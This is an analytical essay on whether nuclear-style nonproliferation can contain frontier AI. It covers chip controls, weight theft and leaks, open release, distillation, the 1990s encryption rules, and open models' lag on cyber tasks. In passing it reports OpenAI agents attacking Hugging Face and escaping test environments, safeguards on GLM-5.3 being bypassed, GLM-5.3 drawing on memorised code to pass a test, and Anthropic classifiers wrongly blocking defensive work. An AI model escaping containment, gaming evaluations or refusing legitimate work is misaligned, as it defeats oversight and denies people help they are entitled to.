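Much of China's compute is scattered or busy serving customers, so an actual training run would take far longer than one that could use all of it. Scarcity forces Chinese companies to choose between training, research and serving customers, and it limits how many large runs they can attempt. Chip controls therefore resemble rationing more than nuclear non-proliferation, which aims to keep most countries from making even one bomb.

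The export controls are also harder to enforce than an agreement would be, because China has not accepted them, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips inside China is not illegal. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, work from a government's own declarations and have a legal right to check them. If the Chinese government agreed to limits, it could order its data centres to register their chips, but other countries would still need to know whether it had declared them all.

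### Many sites, running models and other suppliers

Even a complete count of chips would leave some problems. Developers have usually trained a frontier model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each site sends two bytes per weight after every step. Sending the data takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, while the step itself might take 10. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, which lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it combines its results with the others'. If the sites did this every 500 steps, sending the data would add about 3 per cent to the training time.

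A developer could then put 1,000 chips in each of 100 buildings. Each building would use about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office block, so satellites would be little help in finding them. The published tests of DiLoCo used far smaller models, and combining results less often may make training less efficient. The developer would still need all 100,000 chips, so a good registry could expose a run that satellites missed.

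Limits on training also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. Developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, and can do more work by running more copies, which don't have to share a large cluster. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Some training consists largely of running the model and rewarding good results, so an inspector would find it hard to tell from ordinary use. A limit on each company's total compute would remove the need to tell them apart, but would also restrict how many customers the company could serve.

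China's own chip industry is still far behind. Its main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. These figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

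These figures would be reassuring to a government trying to preserve a lead, but less so to anyone who wants to prevent a particular model from being built at all. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger data centre will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, enough to complete the run in about 103 days on Huawei's chips alone.

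## What does not carry over: a trained model can be copied

Chip controls apply while a developer is training a model. The trained model is a file, and critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that any government can control a file as it controls uranium. The main reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), is that nuclear exporters could act as a cartel because they held materials that nobody could do without, whereas AI has no such input and companies profit from spreading their models. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, agree that trained models are hard to control, because people can share them easily and one person's use does not limit anyone else's.

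The containment problem, as an argument, has five steps:

1. A model's abilities are in its weights, which are a file.
2. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with making it.
3. Sooner or later, somebody who has the file will publish it or lose it.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. Running a copy needs little that a government can withhold.

If all five are true, a dangerous ability that one developer creates will eventually be available to anyone who wants it.

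### The file and what it takes to run it

The weights are nearly all that a thief needs. Running them also requires knowing the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but the research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, notes that a thief might work this out from the weights. An AI agent also needs software that connects it to tools, but writing that software is far easier than training a model.

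Copying a trained model takes far less time and hardware than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit a second, it downloads in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. The training run described earlier took 145 days on chips worth about $3 billion.

A bomb blueprint is as easy to copy as a trained model, but it is useless without fissile material, so the design from the Nth Country Experiment gave nobody a weapon. The accounting that inspectors use to find out whether plutonium is missing would also fail to detect a copied model, because the original file stays in place and the formula for material unaccounted for would give zero.

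Running the copy takes some hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could just hold the weights, but in practice an operator would use 16, in two standard servers. The 16 chips would cost about $480,000 to buy, or $48 an hour to rent at $3 per chip. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, so a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could produce at most 200 tokens a second. The table applies that rate to three kinds of user.

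| Use | Tokens a second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| One small group with two servers | Up to 3,200 | 16 |
| 1,200 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 60,000 | 300 |
| A service giving 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day each | 11.6 million | About 58,000 |

Real systems often fall short of this rate, but many models need less computing because they use only some of their weights for each token. Either way, a government that controls chips could stop a thief from launching a rival to ChatGPT. It could hardly stop a criminal group from running as many agents as took part in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, because that would take 300 chips, well below even the 750-chip limit in the American rental rule of November 2026.

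Criminals can also steal the computing power. According to *FT* (2026), LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, Google's threat researchers have seen gangs and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. One case involved a Chinese espionage group.

Copies of a model are very hard to recall once other people have them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already shared the weights directly with each other, and the weights stayed available.

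It is a prediction that somebody will publish or lose the file. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of publishing or losing its weights. The chance that at least one does so within three years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. If each developer's risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance falls to 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that one careful company can't solve the problem alone, and that better security across the industry would substantially reduce the risk.

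### Open release

The simplest way for weights to spread is for the developer to publish them. Chinese companies do this with some of their best models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K3, concedes that K3 trails the top American models overall but claims that it beats some of them at tasks such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

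*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models exempts open-weight models from American companies. The exemption covers the only kind of release that a developer can't reverse.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. Nvidia clearly stands to benefit, since it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, but the companies' arguments deserve an answer.

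Supporters of open models argue first that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission, which they usually can't do with a closed one. But finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies already in circulation. People who rely on a program for work will install the update, but anyone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old file.

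Open models also increase competition. They are usually cheaper, customers can adapt them, and a hospital or a small country can run one without depending on a few American companies. This benefit is large and certain, whereas the worst harms are still largely hypothetical. A licensing system that banned open release would protect the leading developers from competitors, as critics of licensing fear.

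Hugging Face recently used open-weight models for defence when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on Anthropic's closed models had blocked some of the work because they wrongly classified it as an attack. A developer could meet the same need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model, but a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for access.

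Openness helps defenders more against some dangers than others. The owner of a computer system can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so a model that finds flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. There is therefore a much stronger case for publishing a model that is good at writing software than one that could help make a pathogen.

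Much of the remaining disagreement is about what one more release changes. If a comparable model is already public, keeping a second one closed achieves little, and RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. The first release of a model with a new dangerous ability is different, because afterwards no one else can keep that ability from the public.

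### Theft of weights

Developers that keep their model weights private still have to prevent theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff at AI companies, and defined five security levels based on the kinds of attackers each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, basic staff training |
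| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for most weights, eight layers of defence |

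In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that some of the necessary measures might take about five years. The main difficulty is that a model that earns money has to answer customers over the internet, so a company can't lock it in an isolated room as it could a research model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements, but it doesn't show that any developer has met them.

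Developers rarely say which level they have reached. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections that it expected to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that singled the company out. This places the protections near SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND levels as targets for particular capabilities. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. If it is right, a determined intelligence agency could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

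The size of the model file gives defenders one advantage. Suppose a data centre generates 100,000 tokens a second for its customers, at about four bytes per token. It needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes of text a second, and hardware could block anything faster. At that rate, a thief would need 29 days to extract a terabyte using the whole connection, or almost eight years using only 1 per cent of the traffic to avoid detection. Anthropic's 2025 protections included an early version of such a limit.

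Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. It does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and a company that runs its model in many data centres has to protect every copy. RAND therefore also advised developers to keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people.

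A thief may not need the weights if they can steal the know-how behind a model, such as a better training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to this know-how. Weights can be kept on a guarded server, but know-how is in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and it can leak in a casual conversation. Protecting it from states would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' contacts and travel. The Manhattan Project imposed similar rules, but Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design. A country that steals a training method still needs chips to use it, so chip controls have more effect on this kind of theft than on the theft of weights.

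The best-known losses so far have been leaks rather than break-ins. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, LLaMA, and arguably a second, in January 2024, when a customer's employee posted a model from the French company Mistral. Both developers had given the model file to outsiders. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI, did not involve stolen weights, but they raise doubts about the industry's ability to control what leaves its networks.

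Good security is still useful because it can delay theft. A thief who takes two years to steal a model gets one that is two years old, and by then defenders may have fixed many of the flaws it could exploit. Delay helps less when the model can help design a pathogen, because that knowledge goes out of date more slowly.

### Distillation

Distillation works on a closed model because a competitor needs only the model's answers, not its weights, to train a second model. Answers that show the model's reasoning are especially useful, because the second model can learn from them how to break down a problem. Nuclear technology has no real equivalent, since buying electricity from a reactor does not enable the buyer to build one.

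Developers openly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's models against its terms of use. In early 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy customer might also reach.

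In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions (Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). The NSA, CISA and FBI published a fuller accusation in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and the American models each had allegedly used. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and that the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the customers' identities and locations.

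China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Engadget, Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, so the practice is not limited to China.

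In their public evidence, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated its models, which might explain some of the entries, but the agencies don't say so. The error, if it is one, doesn't refute the general charge, which rests partly on account records that only the American companies and the government have seen.

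The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development also seems too strong. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 16 billion tokens, which would cost about $240,000 at $15 per million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. But token counts understate the value of such data. In 2025 researchers trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning taken from a Google model, and it outperformed an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Distillation can therefore greatly improve a model at low cost, but only if the model is already good, and the developer has to train that model on its own chips.

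Distillation matters for containment because it can turn a closed model's abilities into a public file. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. Anthropic says that companies that copy abilities this way have released the results without similarly strong safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains commercially if governments treat distillation as a security threat.

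Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. It restricts what users can do with the model's recorded reasoning, uses classifiers to spot attempts to extract it, and links accounts that behave alike. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says the system wrongly flags fewer than one request in 1,000. KultureGeek notes that the company made these measurements itself and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Even a 99 per cent reduction may leave enough data to train a model in a narrow skill, since 1,000 good examples can be useful.

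The US government has mostly left companies to deal with distillation themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

### Keeping the most capable models on servers

The developers' best protection is to limit who can use a dangerous model. Anthropic offers Mythos, its strongest cybersecurity model, only to vetted participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, and sells the public a model with some of the same abilities. OpenAI similarly restricts access to Astra's full cyber features. People without access can't query the model to distill it, and a small group of known users is much easier to monitor than millions of anonymous ones.

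A government can also force such a model off the market. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the American export order of June 2026 barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The order was clumsy, but nobody could have switched off a published model for everyone.

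The most capable models mostly remain on their developers' servers at present, so the containment argument goes too far if it implies that every frontier model will be freely available as soon as it exists. The argument is much stronger over several years, because restricted access protects one company's model but can't stop another developer from building an equally capable one and publishing it.

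### The attempt to control encryption

The United States has tried before to stop dangerous software from spreading. In the early 1990s strong encryption was on the Munitions List, the official list of weapons and military equipment, and exporting it without a State Department licence was a crime. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so it generally let companies export mass-market encryption only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

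A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as long.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone encrypt email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, because the controls on software did not apply to print. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

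The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code for an encryption method he had written as a student at Berkeley. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A divided appeals court agreed with Bernstein in May 1999, but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion never became a binding precedent.

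By then the government was already loosening its export controls. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls. In January 2000 the department let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

The controls failed for several reasons, and AI models share only some of them.

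| | Encryption software | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make it | One skilled programmer | A company with billions of dollars of chips |
| What it ran on | Any personal computer | A few specialised servers for the largest models |
| Foreign supply | 805 products from 35 countries by 1999 | A few strong developers, mostly in China |
| Who held the program | Every user | Mostly the developer, unless it published the weights |
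| Commercial demand | Online shopping and banking needed it | Much of the economy wants it |

The foreign products and the demand for secure online trade were probably decisive. American companies could show that the rules cost them sales without depriving foreigners of encryption. Nvidia now makes the same argument about chips. Published AI models are in much the same position as PGP, since a rule against exporting a model that anyone can already download from a foreign website would achieve little. Unpublished frontier models are different, because few companies can make them and their developers still hold the only authorised copies.

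For most of the 1990s, the encryption rules left many people outside the United States using web browsers with weak encryption, because American companies could not ship anything stronger. The rules held back ordinary users, who took whatever came with their computer, but barely slowed anyone determined to get PGP. This was a partial success for a government that wanted to read large amounts of foreign communication, but the same result would be close to the worst outcome for AI, because the people most worth stopping are a determined few.

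Bernstein's lawsuit also leaves open whether an American law could ban publishing weights. The judge protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text. The Biden administration avoided the question by exempting published weights from its AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models.

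## What does not carry over: the same capability gets cheaper to build

Even if every developer kept its weights secret and blocked distillation, others could still match a frontier model by training their own. They would need less compute than the first developer did, because algorithms keep improving. A government that controls large training runs to keep a particular ability from spreading would therefore have to control smaller and smaller runs.

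### How fast the compute requirement falls

If a model takes *C* operations to train today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer who starts *t* years later can reach the same performance with:

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ operations

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in American state laws. The last column gives the time until 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would be enough.

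| Yearly gain (*g*) | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Estimates of *g* cover this whole range. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which puts *g* a little under 3. Their margin of error was 5 to 14 months, which allows values of *g* from 1.8 to 5.3. In work published around December 2025, Epoch AI found higher rates that were broadly consistent with this estimate. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argued that a *g* of 16 to 60 fitted the models of 2023 to 2025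 better. He said his analysis was quick and might contain serious mistakes. The highest of these rates could hardly last three years.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Scher included everything that helps a latecomer, such as better training after the main run, while the 2024 estimate concentrated on the main run. Comparisons between developers also mix progress over time with differences in skill. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from the same month took about 5 × 10²⁴. Yet Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, and Qwen3 scores 146. If Alibaba had released its model a year later, the same figures would have looked like a hundredfold gain in training efficiency in one year.

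The choice of value matters less for policy than the wide range suggests. Even at the lowest value, a factor of 1.8 a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in under four years.

The cost in money falls faster still, because chips also improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which multiplies the yearly saving by about 1.4. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year. In another, GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

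At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million. If *g* is 3 and chips keep improving at the same rate, building the same capability three years later would cost under $3 million. Staff and failed experiments would add to both figures.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Some strong models already fall below the legal thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published less than seven months after Grok 4, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The EU's threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, though the Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 separately. Epoch AI's data include at least eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 that took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

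Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year, but the law would then cover a growing number of small developers. A threshold that followed the formula at *g* = 3 would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years and about 1.4 × 10²³ in six, an amount of compute a university could afford. Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute controls exclude small-scale users, partly to protect privacy, but a threshold that kept covering the same capability would eventually cover them too.

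Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the American power grid. To keep that ability from criminals, a government has to keep lowering its threshold to cover ever smaller models. If it instead wants to know what the most advanced developers are doing, it can let the threshold rise as they spend more. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which suits monitoring the most advanced developers but not keeping a fixed capability from criminals.

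### Cheaper enrichment took decades

Nuclear technology also became cheaper. The first large American enrichment plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of separative work. A modern centrifuge uses about 50. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes around 5,400 units by either method, so the electricity needed fell from 13.5 million kilowatt-hours to 270,000, about what 25 American homes use in a year. This drop makes an enrichment plant much easier to hide.

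The barrier plants started in 1945 and commercial centrifuges arrived in the 1970s. A fiftyfold saving over 30 years is about 14 per cent a year, while a *g* of 3 means developers get 200 per cent more from their compute each year. Governments had time to respond with supplier controls and wider inspections, though often only after a country had exploited the gap.

A nuclear bomb needs the same amount of fissile material however good centrifuges become. Toner imagines a world where a small nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

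### How far behind the followers are

The diffusion lag measures more directly how long an advantage lasts. Most estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, since anyone can use an ability once an open-weight model has it. These estimates include the effects of distillation as well as better algorithms.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months in general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model, found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, and averaged the resulting lags. Under this rule, an open model that was probably slightly worse than an earlier leader could still count as having caught up. When the researchers required it to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models trailed the leader by an average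 of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public tests. It also says that the leading companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost half.

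In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

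AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, none with active defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances that April.

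The next open model from Zhipu, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, suggests a shorter gap, because it reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. In a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce that difference, but this is only one test, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu.

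| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the methods differ and a single new release can change the result. Test scores can also exaggerate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model drew partly on code it had memorised in training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too.

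Running a capable model also gets cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude and would have paid 28 cents for V4-Pro at advertised prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once such models run without a connection to a data centre, methods borrowed from nuclear verification are no longer enough.

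### The leaders meet each danger first

Better algorithms help the leading developers too, which is the main reason to think that oversight of a few companies could still work. Pilz and colleagues argue that the same improvement has both an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets every developer reach a higher level on the same budget.

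Suppose one company can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a smaller rival 10²⁵ and a university laboratory 10²³. At *g* = 3, the rival can match the company's first model after 2.1 years, and the laboratory can match it after 6.3. But when the rival matches it, the company's 10²⁶ operations will achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ at the start. The company's advantage grows if it also spends more money or keeps its best methods secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than 20 times the figure for GPT-3 three years earlier.

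Most new dangers should therefore appear first in the models of a few rich companies. Governments could require those companies to test for these dangers and report them before anyone else can build similar models. This makes compute thresholds more useful than the fall in required compute alone suggests. Officials can use a high threshold to see what is coming, even though it can't stop others from building the same thing later.

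There are exceptions. A specialised model may be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Leaders can also fail to notice what their models can do, or publish the weights and end the interval before followers catch up. Performance on some tasks also has an upper limit. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no advantage. If designing a particular weapon works the same way, followers will catch up completely.

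### When a better model is a defence

A lead over potential attackers protects people only if defenders can use it. A nuclear weapon built in 1945 would still destroy a city, however advanced the other side's weapons were. But a software attack depends on flaws that the defender could have fixed.

Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws. The defender's model finds 90 and the developer fixes them. An attacker's weaker model can find 60 of the original 100. If the 90 include all 60, the attacker has nothing left to use. If the two models find flaws independently, the attacker can still find about 6 unfixed flaws, and one may be enough for an attack. How much the defender's lead helps depends on whether the stronger model finds nearly everything the weaker one can, and on whether people install the repairs.

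Anthropic tried this approach with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, its vetted users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The restricted release gave defenders about four months before GLM-5.3, a model that Anthropic considers comparable, became available to everyone, but flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

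Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, describe an experiment with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published the code for some security fixes but not yet sent them to users. The AI model GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on a user's computer. Mozilla could shorten the delay or publish the code later, but it can't fix Firefox for users who ignore updates.

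Institutions that change slowly have a harder time defending themselves against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives two views on defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both can be right, since large software companies can defend many customers at once, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody updates.

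In biology, the stronger model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Treatments also take time to reach people. The first Covid-19 vaccine was developed in record time, but it still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, longer than any of the lags in the table.

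### Using the interval

Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely through controls on chips, weights and use. She thinks governments should expect the capability to spread and use the lag to prepare.

For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other vital services, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She calls these sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

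*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Adaptation measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting gangs, patching software and keeping offline copies of patients' records, respectively.

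Four to seven months is long enough to fix many programs but far too short to replace a hospital's computers or build a vaccine factory. That slower work has to begin before a dangerous model exists, so Toner wants better forecasts as well as delays in open release, though she objects to making permanent denial the goal. AI Frontiers likewise describes export controls as a way to gain time, which a government then has to use.

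*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that one leaked model can defeat nonproliferation, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look much the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender and the links.

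Resilience may also be cheaper and restrict freedom less than nonproliferation. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military action, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Similar control over AI would be more intrusive because it would extend to ordinary computers.

This argument is convincing for fraud and most cyberattacks, where people can recover from a failure and improve their defences. It is weaker for a disaster from which society might not recover, because there may be no chance to learn from it. Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. For a capability with no adequate defence, holding back the first model that has it and securing that model's weights are very valuable, even if they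 delay the capability's spread by only a year.

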